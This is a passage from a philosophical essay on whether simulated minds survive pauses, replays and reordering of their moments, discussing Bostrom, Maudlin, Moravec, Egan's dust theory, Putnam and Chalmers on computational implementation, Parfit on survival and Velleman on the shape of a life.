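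Nick Bostrom (1999) raised three worries in reply, though he didn't claim that Finney was wrong. First, it seems to matter ethically whether someone runs a simulation of a suffering person more often than necessary. Second, if people should reason as if they were randomly selected observers, whether repeated runs count more than once affects how they should weigh evidence. Third, he found it strange that two slightly different programs would give two subjects, while removing the last small difference would leave no fact about whether there were one or two.

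Finney accepted that if people can't detect replays of their suffering, the replays don't matter. He asked whether you would notice if the even-numbered days of your life ran a thousand times and the odd-numbered days only once. You wouldn't, but that doesn't answer the worry about evidence, because whether repeats count would affect what you should believe even if your life felt the same. Suppose someone knows this is happening to her but has lost track of the date. If every run counts, she should think today is about a thousand times more likely to be an even-numbered day than an odd-numbered one. If repeats count for nothing, she should think the two equally likely.

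Finney answered the third worry by saying that sameness isn't difference, so nobody should expect an exact repeat to count as a second thing. But two patients with the same headache have two headaches, even if neither knows about the other. If their experiences differ only in the colour of a curtain, changing one curtain to match the other shouldn't leave the number of headaches unsettled. Finney showed that the simulated person can't find out how many runs there are, but his conclusion that there is no fact to find out is as weak as the argument Zuboff's scientists make from what a neuron can't register.

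Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, names the two positions. *Duplication* holds that two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences. *Unification* holds that they have one, which both brains produce. The disagreement is about how many experiences there are, regardless of whether they belong to one person or two.

Bostrom's ethical argument for duplication imagines someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. On unification, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. If the universe is also infinite and chance processes can produce any brain state, then every possible painful state already exists somewhere, and on unification nobody could ever cause any pain. Bostrom finds this unacceptable. He thinks such moral consequences are part of what it means to ask how many experiences there are, which would answer the objection that an unwelcome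 moral conclusion doesn't show that a view is false.

His other argument concerns science in a universe that large. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 K, but somewhere other observers see 3.1 K through error or illusion. If duplication is true, far more observers see the true value, so seeing 2.7 is evidence that the value is 2.7. If unification is true, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so this reason for trusting the measurement fails. Bostrom adds that your brain might then stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because some distant brain had already been in the same state.

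Zuboff's was the only explicit view Bostrom found in the literature, and it favoured unification. Zuboff imagines swapping the matter of two identical brains on an operating table, piece by piece. If you start as one brain, you seem to end up on the other side without moving at any step, so Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the swap may raise a puzzle about who you are, but there were two streams of experience throughout.

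### Splitting a computer into two

If two computers have two experiences, one computer that gradually becomes two must gain a second experience at some point. Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on thick copper wires. He draws an imaginary plane along the middle of a wire, where no current crosses, then puts a thin sheet of insulation in the plane, cuts through it and moves the halves apart. He does the same to every other component until there are two complete computers. Drawing a plane changes nothing, and moving two insulated halves apart doesn't seem to matter, so he concludes that the insulation creates the second experience. Without it, current could have crossed from one half into the other to get around an obstacle. The insulation prevents this, and the halves can then compute separately.

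But the insulation is very like Maudlin's metal plate. No current crossed the plane before the sheet was added, and none crosses it now, so on Maudlin's supervenience claim the sheet can't turn one experience into two. Computationalists who define computation by active causes also have a problem, because the two halves of the thick wire already carried current side by side. The original computer might then contain two chains of causes, or as many as we choose to divide it into. Counterfactual structure may therefore be needed to count computations, even if active causes are what make something a computation.

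Splitting the computer one component at a time duplicates parts of the experience. A pair of separate logic gates is too simple to have any experience, but a large enough separate section produces part of the experience on its own. That part then occurs twice, while the rest still occurs only once.

Unreliable components lead to a stranger result. Suppose a run goes exactly as planned on a computer whose gates can fail. Bostrom distinguishes three ways this could happen:

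- Each gate has a reliable core and a fault that could disable it, but no fault occurs. The computer carries out the program.
- Some faults occur, but the random outputs happen to be right. The computer only mimics the program.
- The gates have no reliable core. Each simply has a 99 per cent tendency to give the right output, and every output is right.

In the third case, a run of 1,000 gate operations has about one chance in 23,000 of containing no errors. If such a run happens, it's unclear whether the computer has carried out the program. One could gradually lower the gates' reliability until their outputs were pure chance. It seems arbitrary to say that the whole experience vanishes at some exact percentage, and there is no reason for one part of it to vanish before another. Bostrom concludes that the *quantity* of experience falls smoothly. A computer might produce 0.85 of a mind, or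 0.3 units of a pain that feels just like a whole one. There is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people do.

If experience can come in fractions, consciousness could also fade as Finney's tables grow, without any change in what the experience is like. Bostrom uses this idea against Chalmers's argument about Joe, whose experience could shrink in quantity while he still saw bright red, so he would not be mistaken about it. One could instead say that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer carries out the program. Anyone who accepts Maudlin's supervenience claim has to reject the fraction, because a lucky run could involve exactly the same physical activity as a reliable one and would then have the whole experience.

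The value of the five-moment life depends on whether we accept duplication or unification. Each total below is the sum of the experiences, regardless of who has them, assuming that a replay contains no experiences.

| What the computers do | Duplication | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| One full run | 3 | 3 |
| Two full runs | 6 | 3 |
| One full run and one replay | 3 | 3 |
| A run of M1 to M3, then the shuffled day computed afresh | 1 | 3 |

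The last row describes the way to produce the shuffled day from saved states with the least computation. The earlier run contributes −2, −1 and 1, or −2 altogether, and the shuffled day contributes 3. On duplication, the total is therefore 1, which is worse than a single ordered run because the bad morning happens twice. The operator could bring the total back to 3 by loading M1, M2 and M3 from a recording the second time.

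When moments are very short, the repeats can outweigh everything else. If a computer produces ten seconds of pain backwards in one-millisecond steps, restarting from the beginning to reach each state, it needs about 50 million steps. On duplication, if every step adds a millisecond of pain, the total is nearly 14 hours of pain. Running the ten seconds once and loading the saved states in reverse order would keep the total at ten seconds.

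## Whether scattered states need a machine at all

So far, a computer has always produced the shuffled day, even if it only loaded stored states. But if timing, order and place make no difference to the person, M4 could run in one galaxy and M2 in another, a billion years apart. Perhaps nobody needs to build a computer at all. A large universe might already contain, among its rocks and gas clouds, a physical state matching each state of her day. Zuboff's story reaches a similar conclusion about neurons, and Moravec and Egan have explored the idea for computations.

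### Moravec's clock and playbook

In Moravec's weather simulation, a second program draws clouds from the numbers. He points out that an enormous table could do this instead, by listing a picture for every possible state of the machine. The right table will turn any process into any series of pictures. Suppose a book describes a world instant by instant, with a clock reading on each page. An ordinary clock, read with this book, simulates that world. Even the clock is unnecessary, because a reader can turn the pages at any pace.

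Moravec keeps this idea of simulation, though one could conclude that it is too loose. He draws on Plato's view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. For Moravec, every interpretation of every process is a reality in its own right, and a computer, a brain or a book is only a way of looking at that reality. On this view, the jostling atoms of a rock are a self-aware mind under the right playbook, and the mind's life makes sense to it even if nobody outside ever finds the playbook.

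Moravec then applies this to cruelty, arguing that people who build sealed simulations of individuals in agony are "not necessarily more wicked" than novelists with unhappy characters, because the suffering already exists and the builders only observe it. On this view, running the simulation adds no suffering to the world inside it and matters only through its effects outside, for instance if it warps the people who watch or if a tortured mind escapes into the data networks. He agrees that mistreating a real person is worse than writing a cruel scene, but only because it is more likely to have bad consequences in our own future.

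This goes much further than Moravec's claim that a simulation can run intermittently or backwards. An intermittent run still has a machine that applies the rule, but the clock doesn't apply it, so if anyone worked out the person's day, it was whoever wrote the playbook. Moravec describes a library of all possible books, shelved alphabetically, in which finding a book takes as much effort as writing it because the reader has to choose every letter. The playbook has the same drawback. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* argues that attempts to find minds in such objects fail because of computational complexity. If translating the clock's ticks takes as much calculation as simulating the day, the clock has done none of that calculation.

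The difficulty of translation is a good reason not to use a clock as a computer. But Moravec can reply that it has no bearing on whether the person inside is in pain, because she doesn't need an outsider to find her. A better answer to Moravec would show that the clock isn't carrying out her computation.

### Egan's dust and the orderly world

According to the dust theory, the states of a life can lie anywhere in space and time, and the pattern they form is enough for the experience. Egan describes the ideas in Moravec's essay as essentially identical to the theory. To the objection that scattered states have no causal connection, he answers that the theory's whole point is that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. He says he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

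A falling barometer correlates with storms without causing them, so causation can't be simple correlation. Causation might still be a more elaborate pattern of correlations, but this wouldn't rescue the dust theory, because a correlation concerns what usually goes with what. If the dust is rich enough to contain every life, a speck that matches M3 has specks matching M4 somewhere in its future, but it also has specks matching every other possible afternoon. M3 then has no special correlation with M4. Somebody who already knows the day can pick out the right specks, but that doesn't show that the specks are correlated.

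Egan himself takes the theory "not very seriously", because our world is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, he argues, arrangements in which chaos surrounded the observers would outnumber those with uniform physical laws by billions to one. Suppose someone initially thinks the dust theory is a thousand times more likely than a theory on which nearly all observers see an orderly world. If only one dust observer in a billion sees such order, then seeing it should change those odds to a million to one against the dust theory.

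Moravec expects order from much the same collection of worlds. In daily life we come across the number 5 more often than 53,783,425,456, because the longer number requires more digits to be right. Similarly, he thinks, we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that can produce our minds. Egan counts arrangements, while Moravec gives more weight to simple ones. It is hard to see what justifies Moravec's weights if all interpretations are equally real. But Egan's count is also open to doubt, because an infinite collection contains infinitely many observers in orderly worlds and infinitely many in disorderly ones, and the proportion depends on how one groups them.

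A defender of dust can also say that some dust observers remember an orderly past, so our memories don't rule out that we are among them. But anyone who takes this seriously loses, as Zuboff's Spoilars did, the evidence about brains and computers that made the theory attractive.

### Seven minutes of a clock

The argument behind this comes from an appendix to Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* quotes its conclusion that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings affect, which includes nearly everything. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

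Putnam's argument exploits the simple mapping account of implementation. *Computation in Context* (2024) explains that, on this account, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states so that the transitions also match. Searle had a looser argument against the same account, which Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, illustrates with a brick wall. The wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so some pattern in their activity surely has the structure of a computer running Microsoft Word. Putnam gave a method for finding such a pattern, so he didn't have to assume that one exists.

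The recipe works like this for a machine that goes from state A to B, from B to A, and from C to A. If the machine starts in A, its first seven states are A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A clock that shows the minutes from 12:00 to 12:06 goes through the same seven states if we label the even minutes "A" and the odd minutes "B". With other labels, it would go through any other series, including M1 to M5 or a day of torture.

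Putnam's own example is a rock. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so he argues that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Each minute of its history can therefore have its own label.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, makes two objections. First, the rock's transitions aren't reliable. If a lorry had shaken the ground at 12:03, the rock might have entered an unlabelled state. Second, the labels leave out C. The machine would go to A if somebody put it in C, but no state of the clock corresponds to C, so nothing about the clock makes this true. Chalmers requires a system to make the right transition from every state, including those that never occur. The sequence A, B, A, B is only a record of one run of the machine, called a *trace*.

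He then shows that both faults are easy to repair. An ordinary clock is already reliable, and C can be included by adding a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. The dial is at 1 in the actual run, but it could have been at 2.

| Clock | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A | B | A | B |

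If the dial had been at 2, the clock would have started in C and gone to A, as the machine would. Chalmers proves that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, provided the clock never runs out of new states. He accepts this result because such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Like a wind-up toy, each can follow only one course from a given starting state.

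Inputs make the task harder. Suppose the machine has a button that sends it to C from any state. If someone presses a button beside the clock at 12:02, the clock will still show 12:03 a minute later, which is labelled B. Chalmers gets round this too, by having the system keep a record of every input. It then enters a different physical state for every possible series of inputs, and each of these states can have the right label. Now take a machine that works out whether a number is prime and then prints 0 whatever the answer. Oddly, a device that prints 0 without doing any work would implement the same automaton, as long as it had a dial and a record of its inputs.

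### Parts that affect one another

Chalmers concludes that the problem comes from treating each state as a single undivided thing. A brain's state consists of the states of billions of parts, and the next state of each part depends on what other parts are doing. He therefore turns to *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states have separate parts. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules require, for every combination of states they could be in.

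Two lamps are enough to show the difference. At each step, lamp 1 takes the state lamp 2 had in the previous step. Lamp 2 is on if exactly one lamp was on in the previous step, and otherwise it is off. Starting with only lamp 1 on, the pair cycles through three states.

| Step | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off |
| 1 | off | on |
| 2 | on | on |
| 3 | on | off |

Someone could label the minutes of one clock to match the first column and those of a second clock to match the second. If both start at minute 0, they reproduce the table. But if the second clock starts one minute ahead, both lamps are on according to the labels, so the first lamp should stay on and the second should turn off. Instead, the first turns off and the second stays on, because the clocks move to minutes 1 and 2. To follow the table, the first clock would have to respond to the change in the second, but nothing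 connects them.

A mapping made after the fact fails in this way because it fits only the combinations that occurred. Twenty lamps have more than a million combinations, and seven minutes of history include at most seven of them. Each lamp also needs its own region, so no one can read all the lamps off a single clock. Moravec anticipates part of this objection by pointing out that a book can be interactive if it tells the reader to turn to a different page for each answer, and that a larger playbook could cover every possible input. But the clock would tick the same way whatever the input, so the reader would have to produce the responses.

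The specks of dust fail the test too, because changing a speck that matches M3 would not affect a speck that matches M4 on the far side of the galaxy. Chalmers still holds this kind of view in his 2022 book *Reality+*. He writes in *Précis of Reality+* that physical computation requires "a certain sort of causal and counterfactual structure".

### Objections to Chalmers's test

Chalmers himself found a remaining loophole in the test. In a system of three parts, each part could record the complete contents of all three at every step. Every part would then carry a record of the whole past, so labels could always give it the right value, even for combinations that never occurred. The system would triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. A system with as many parts as a brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second of brain time. Such a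 system is unlikely to exist, but Chalmers thinks the definition should exclude it anyway. He suggests requiring the same mechanism to underlie each transition, but admits that he doesn't know how to spell this out.

In another respect the test may be too strict. An ordinary computer moves data to wherever its memory has space, so a part of the simulated person may not stay in one region. Chalmers suggests treating this in two stages, where the hardware implements a more complicated automaton and that automaton implements the person. A simulation that passes from disk to disk over four centuries would need the same treatment.

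Other critics doubt that the test singles out one computation. Shagrir argues that one system can implement several complex automata at once, each of which would have a different mind, and that this counts against the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two suitable programs would have two minds. That is easier to accept when somebody installed both programs than when the second mind is a by-product of the first. Sprevak argues more broadly that Chalmers's account doesn't block the triviality arguments, and also finds it not general enough and unclear about some key relations. Schweizer responds differently, by giving up the version of computationalism that these arguments threaten.

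The most serious objection, though, is the one Maudlin raised with Olympia, that transitions a system never makes shouldn't affect what it experiences. Chalmers says only, in a footnote, that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replaces Putnam's strong conclusion with a weaker one, that over a limited time every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a given program. If what actually happens in a system is enough for an experience, a trace should be enough too, which again implies that minds are everywhere.

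But doubts about counterfactuals do little to support the idea that scattered dust could make up a mind. The two clocks never affect each other, and neither do specks in different galaxies, so both fail even a test that considers only actual causes, such as Barnes's requirement of active causes, which seemed the best answer to Olympia. A rock is harder to exclude, because its atoms do affect one another, and someone ingenious enough might match those interactions to the steps of a program. To exclude it, we seem to need a test that includes counterfactuals.

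### Three places to stop

Whether someone who accepts a rearranged life must also accept dust depends on why they accept the rearrangement. If they accept it because the person living that life wouldn't notice, they must accept dust too, since a person made of dust wouldn't notice either. If they accept it because elapsed time isn't part of a computation, they can allow a century's pause and still insist that something carry out the transitions. There are at least three places to draw the line, from most permissive to strictest.

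The most permissive view requires causal links *within* each moment but not between moments. It accepts a shuffled day even if five unconnected machines compute the five moments, each starting from a state that arose by chance. This view has independent support, because experiencing a change seems to take a process of some length, while M4 could feel the same even if M3 had never happened. A person who came into being by accident at the start of M4 could experience the same afternoon. What counts as an experience on this view depends on how long a moment is. If a single step is enough, one suitable physical event might count, which is uncomfortably close to dust theory. If a moment takes several hundred steps with the right interactions, ordinary rocks and clouds are unlikely to qualify.

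A stricter view also requires each moment to come, by the rule, from the one before it in the simulated life. This still allows pauses, slow running and moves between machines. In the shuffled day, the ordered chain that ends with the second computer's M4 and M5 meets the requirement, but the repeats of M1 to M3 are not part of that chain. Memory gives a separate reason for this view. To remember breakfast, and not merely seem to, the person must be in her present state partly because of the breakfast. Lewis relied on a similar dependence when he denied that Sam and Fred were one traveller.

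Suppose a power cut wipes out the state at the end of M3, and electrical noise happens to write exactly the same digits back. The afternoon goes on as it would have, but this view awkwardly implies that the morning and afternoon don't belong to one connected life, because the link between them is broken. A hedonist who adds up the moments still gets a total of 3, and may not care about the broken link.

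The strictest view also requires the moments to occur in the right external order. Maudlin's claim that causal structure depends on time supports this view, as does Phillips's claim that experience has the order it presents. But on an ordinary computer causes come before their effects, so any day with the right causal links between its moments is already in the right external order, whatever the gaps. The extra requirement therefore matters only in exotic cases, such as Pruss's rigid gears or a life involving time travel. Order alone doesn't rule out dust either, since Putnam's rock goes through its labelled states in the right order and on time.

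| Case | Links within moments | Links between moments too | External order as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century's pause | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Shuffled day from saved states | accepts every moment | accepts the ordered chain | accepts the ordered chain |
| Five unconnected machines, starting states found by luck | accepts | accepts only separate fragments | accepts only separate fragments |
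| A life in Pruss's gears | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Single states scattered by chance | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The last row assumes that a moment takes more than one state. All three views allow for a real accident in which particles drift together and work as a brain for a second. Physicists call such brains *Boltzmann brains*, after Ludwig Boltzmann. In a large enough universe, these accidents could supply every moment of every possible day, and the most permissive view would accept them as scattered lives. A whole connected day could also occur by accident, though far more rarely. However, these brains don't depend on an interpretation, because each one needs matter that really behaves like a brain, so how many there are is a question for physics.

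### If every life already exists

Suppose the operator of the second computer is deciding whether to run the five-moment day or leave the machine off. If the dust theory is true, the day exists either way, with its bad start and its good end. So does a version in which every moment is ten points worse. The operator can't create the first day or prevent the worse one. Likewise, a doctor who treats a patient's pain can't reduce the amount of pain that exists. Total welfare, if there is such a total, would be the same whatever anyone did.

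Bostrom's duplication view that a second run adds a second experience doesn't help here, because counting runs only makes sense if a run requires a machine. If any matter contains every life under some mapping, the computer's atoms contain the person's day whether the power is on or off.

Moravec tries to leave room for choice by saying that we each find our own way through the possible worlds and select the one we must then live in. But on his view the versions of us who choose differently are just as real, and so are the people they meet. A kind choice changes what the chooser goes on to see, but it doesn't spare anyone, because the victim of the cruel choice exists regardless. So a person has a reason to avoid unpleasant people, but no reason to prevent suffering they will never come across.

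Readers have asked Egan why characters who believe the dust theory still pursue their goals, if versions of them must go through the same events anyway. He replies that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story. This is psychologically believable, but it doesn't give the characters a reason to pursue their goals.

The dust theory's intolerable conclusion for ethics makes it poor support for the equivalence argument, even though it doesn't prove the theory false. Someone who says that the shuffled day is as good for the person as the ordered one presumably also thinks that producing either is better than producing a day of torture. But on the dust theory, the same lives exist whichever of the three days is produced, and even if none is.

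It also means that the theory can't guide a decision, even for someone who finds it likely. Suppose an operator is 90 per cent sure of the dust theory, but thinks that if it is false, simulating an hour of torture would add an hour of torture to the world. If the theory is true, the choice makes no difference. The operator should therefore expect the simulation to add six minutes of torture on average, and the dust theory gives no reason to run it anyway.

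## Survival, plans and the order of good and bad times

According to the welfare premise, a shuffled day that contains every experience of the ordered day is just as good for the person. But people care about more than which experiences occur. They want to be there for the good ones, and they care how their lives turn out and what becomes of their children. Rearranging the moments might spoil these things without changing what any moment feels like.

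### Parfit on survival

Someone about to enter a simulation will want to know whether she will survive. In *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that what matters is a relation he calls R, rather than being the same person. R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Two stages of a life are connected if, for example, the later one remembers an experience of the earlier one, carries out its intention or still holds one of its beliefs. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many connections over a day as there are in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can link an old woman to a childhood she has mostly forgotten.

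In Parfit's best-known argument for this view, surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a different body. Both resulting people seem to remember her life. She can't be identical with both, because they are two people. But if only one transplant had worked, she would have survived, and it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could turn survival into death. So she has what matters in survival, even though neither person is her.

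Parfit also thinks that questions about identity can lack an answer. In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), he imagines operations that replace more and more of his cells with exact duplicates. For some operations in the middle of the range, he denies that he either will or won't feel the pain of the person who wakes up, though it seems that one of these must be true. Once we know which cells the surgeons replaced and what the resulting person remembers, he says, we know everything that happened, and we are only choosing how to describe it. He compares such cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. It may be neither true nor false that this is the same club, even if we know all the facts about it.

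### Which causes are good enough

Parfit considers three views of the right kind of cause. It could be the normal cause, which for human beings includes the continued existence of enough of the brain. It could be any reliable cause, such as a machine that scans people on Earth, destroys their bodies and builds exact copies on Mars. Or it could be any cause at all.

He prefers the last answer. If artificial eyes gave a blind person the same visual experiences as natural ones, and just as accurately, it would be silly to reject them because they work in an unusual way. Reliability matters when deciding whether to step into a scanner, since nobody wants to use one that usually fails. But if an unreliable treatment happens to cure a patient, the cure is as good as one from a reliable treatment.

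Parfit (1993) points out that someone could accept the argument from the divided brain and still think the normal cause matters greatly, because each half of the original brain survives in that case. Whether the cause matters therefore needs a separate argument, and the answer affects which rearranged lives are acceptable.

A life with long gaps is the easiest case to accept, because each state still comes from the one before. If the person was once a human being, her states lost their normal cause when she entered the computer, before any pause. If she has always been a simulation, the rule that produces each state from the last is as normal a cause as she could have. It may be unclear whether she exists during a gap, just as it is unclear whether a watch exists while it lies in pieces, but this doesn't seem to matter once the simulation or the watch is running again.

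The gap requires one change to Parfit's definition, which calls for enough psychological connections over every day. A century-long gap contains about 36,500 days of external time on which the person thinks nothing, so the days in the definition have to be days of internal time. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), suggests a similar change for time travellers, whose psychological connections have to follow the order of their personal time.

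Backups raise a different problem. Suppose a computer saves the person's state at midnight and breaks down eighteen hours later, at six in the evening. An operator restores the midnight state on another machine. The restored person continues the life of the person at midnight, but she remembers nothing of those eighteen hours. What should the person at five o'clock, an hour before the breakdown, think about her future?

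Parfit would tell her not to worry much. He had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the half-hour before he fell asleep, and he once found a letter under his razor that he didn't remember writing. That half-hour was a short branch that the person who woke up didn't remember, but Parfit didn't regard falling asleep as death. He also discusses imaginary people who get a new body every year from a machine that copies and destroys the old one, and he adds that they make a blueprint of themselves every day in case of accidents. Losing less than a day would matter little to them. Parfit accepts that a long branch is different. If a copy of him had lived its own life for forty years, its survival would comfort him much less when he died.

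The comparison with the sleeping pill is weaker than it looks, because Parfit's brain continued through the night and kept many of the beliefs and desires he had in the forgotten half-hour. After the breakdown, everything in the restored person comes from midnight or earlier, so nothing that happened at five o'clock affects her.

Gustafsson thinks cases like these show that psychology can't be all that matters. If the only connections that count are memories that run forward in time, the person at five o'clock isn't connected to anybody after the breakdown. Learning that there was a backup should then be no comfort to her, which is hard to believe. But if a chain can also run back to midnight and forward again, the two people with halves of one brain are also linked, through the person they both remember being. Each should then care about the other's future as if it were her own, which also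 seems wrong.

Gustafsson argues that counting shared beliefs and desires as connections doesn't solve the problem unless we restrict how people come to share them. One of the two might write a philosophy paper that converts the other to many of her beliefs, and this shouldn't make the other's future hers. He concludes that the continuity must come from a continuing brain. If he is right, uploading a mind to a computer may not preserve what matters, even if the simulated brain is conscious. If it doesn't, a person who started out as a human being would already have lost what matters in an ordinary simulation, and computing her moments out of order would make no further difference.

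### Moments that don't depend on one another

The choice of cause matters most when nothing passes from one moment to the next. Suppose a formula gives the state at the start of each moment directly from the original description of the person. Five machines can then compute the five moments without exchanging any information. In M4, the person seems to remember breakfast, and it did happen as she remembers, but M1 played no part in causing the memory.

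Parfit describes a similar case in which a climber is knocked unconscious in a fall and later learns from his companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but this isn't a real memory, because it comes from his companion's account, not his own experience. Parfit allows for "quasi-memories", which could include memories that surgeons copy from somebody else's brain, but even these have to depend causally on the original experience, and the person's memory of breakfast does not.

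Parfit's phrase "any cause" is less clear. He might mean that M4 has to depend on M3 in some way, however odd, or that no dependence is necessary. *Identity Is Not What Matters* (2005), a set of lecture notes, lists "R with any cause" and "R even uncaused" as separate options. Gustafsson reports that, according to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Parfit favoured the view that no dependence is necessary when asked about this. Parfit's argument about the unreliable treatment also suggests this view, since a patient who recovers without treatment is as healthy as one a doctor cured.

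| Rearranged life | Normal cause | Any reliable cause | Any cause | No causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of a century | accepts, if a program can be a normal cause | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Restored from a backup | doubtful | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Each moment by formula from the start of the day | rejects | accepts only if a common source is enough | accepts only if a common source is enough | accepts |
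| Starting states found by luck | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The most permissive answer, that no causal link is necessary, has a serious problem. In a large enough universe, chance would produce somebody who continues M3 in any way we can describe. On this view, the person in M3 has what matters in survival whatever happens to her computer, so she has no reason to fear its destruction. She also has as much reason to fear every terrible afternoon that chance produces as the one on her own machine. It seems better to require some causal link, even a strange one, because otherwise concern for one's own future can't guide any choice.

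### What to expect from a shuffled day

Suppose a scanner will record a woman tonight and destroy her body, and a computer will then simulate the next day of her life. She may ask whether the simulation will contain any experience. That question has an answer, which could be bad news. If she is told that it will, she may still ask whether the experience will be *hers*, and Parfit would say that this question may be empty.

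On Parfit's view, she should look forward to the simulated day, or dread it, much as she would an ordinary one. If the computer runs M1 to M5 in order with a century between them, she should expect a bad morning and a good evening, and no waiting. She may still be afraid. Parfit admits that at some level he might fear the journey to Mars, but he thinks this fear would be irrational. Somebody who believes she can survive only with her own brain should instead see tonight's scan as her death. She might still feel sorry for the person with the bad morning, but she would have no further reason to fear for herself because of the timetable.

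If the computer uses the formula, all five moments depend on tonight's scan, so the childhood memories in each really come from her childhood. But none of the moments depends on another. If survival requires a causal link and a common source doesn't provide one, she divides into five people, each of whom lives for one moment and is wrong about having lived through the rest of the day. Tonight she has as much reason to dread M1 as to look forward to M5, but the person in M1 has no good evening ahead of her.

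The shuffled day from saved states also contains a dead end. The second computer's M4 and M5 continue the life from the earlier run, but its M1, M2 and M3 are repeats. It computes M3 last, in year 400, and nothing continues from it. If the person in this M3 learned how she was made, she would learn that she is about to stop and that the good afternoon that would have followed took place long ago.

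Parfit discusses a similar problem with a traveller who is about to die on Earth while his copy is already living on Mars. He suggests that the traveller direct his concern back to the point where the two lives divided and then forward along the copy's life. He says this is difficult, but that the difficulty doesn't show it is a mistake. It is even harder in the shuffled day, because the copy's future is already in the past by the outside clock, and people usually care more about future pleasures and pains than past ones. Pruss assumed that the outside clock determines what is still to come when he said Alice should dread her next bad experience, and the person in M3 can take little comfort from that view. On Parfit's view, the date shouldn't matter in itself, though what she can look forward to may depend on it.

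### Velleman and the life that gets better

Even if the woman survives in every way that matters, the value of her day may not equal the sum of the values of its moments. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) asks readers to compare two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and slides into misery in old age. Each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are the same. Velleman expects most people to think the life that improves is better for the person who lives it.

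Dorsey (2015) calls this the shape of a life hypothesis, and reports that many philosophers take it as decisive evidence against popular principles about welfare, including the view that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its parts. Velleman only needs the preference for the improving life to be reasonable, because the additive view rules that preference out altogether. He doesn't insist that the improving life is better.

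He adds that the additive view has strange consequences for biographies. If an unhappy childhood permanently lowers a life's total, then the first few chapters already limit how well the whole life can go. But readers can know that somebody's first fifteen years were miserable without thinking that the person now has fifteen bad years to make up for.

Michael Slote suggested that order matters because good things count for more if they come late in life. Velleman doubts this. He thinks a politician who didn't know his own age would be indifferent between having ten years of success in his thirties and having them in his fifties. The politician would start to care only if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow rise, while the earlier one would come before a collapse.

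Velleman proposes that later events change the *meaning* of earlier ones. A politician's years of campaigning were worthwhile if they lead to an election victory, but wasted if he gives up and wins the lottery, even if the lottery makes him just as happy. Similarly, ten difficult years of marriage may be the foundation of a happy later marriage to the same person, or may be wasted if the happy marriage is to somebody else. Later events can't change how bad the difficult years were at the time, but Velleman thinks those years do less damage to the life as a whole if something good came of them.

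This leads Velleman to separate how well off a person is at each moment from how good her life is, and to deny that any formula leads from one to the other. He says that we judge a person's welfare at a moment without considering how that moment combines with others, so we shouldn't expect the results to add up. Similarly, we can't value egg rolls separately and add the results, because the value of a second one depends on whether you already have one on your plate. King (2018) also discusses the idea that welfare at a moment and the goodness of a life are distinct values that need separate theories.

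### The shape of the five-moment day

The person's day improves steadily if she lives through the five moments in internal order, regardless of the order in which the computer runs them, but it goes up and down if she lives through them in the shuffled external order. Simply adding up how good each moment is gives the same total in both cases.

As an illustration, a view like Slote's might give the five positions in the lived order weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, so that later moments count slightly more.

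| Lived order | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 (internal order) | 3 | 4.3 |
| 2, −1, 3, −2, 1 (external order) | 3 | 2.7 |
| 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 (fully backwards) | 3 | 1.7 |

On this view, whether shuffling harms the person depends on which order she lives through. Velleman's view depends less on when events happen, because he thinks the relations between events matter, rather than timing in itself.

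Suppose the person quarrels in M1 with her brother, who lives in the same simulation. They make up in M4, and M5 is their happiest evening together in years. If the second computer starts M4 from a saved state, the reconciliation still results from the quarrel, because the earlier run computed the quarrel and everything that followed from it. The chain that ends with M4 and M5 therefore improves over time. The repeat of the morning stops before the reconciliation, so as a separate life it is short and mostly unhappy.

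If M4 begins from a state that arose by luck, the story is different even though every moment feels the same. The brother and sister think they have mended a quarrel, but neither the quarrel in M1 nor anything they did in M2 or M3 helped bring them to this point. In Velleman's terms, their reconciliation is a windfall that they mistake for something they worked for. The plain sum is still 3, but the narrative value he describes seems to be gone.

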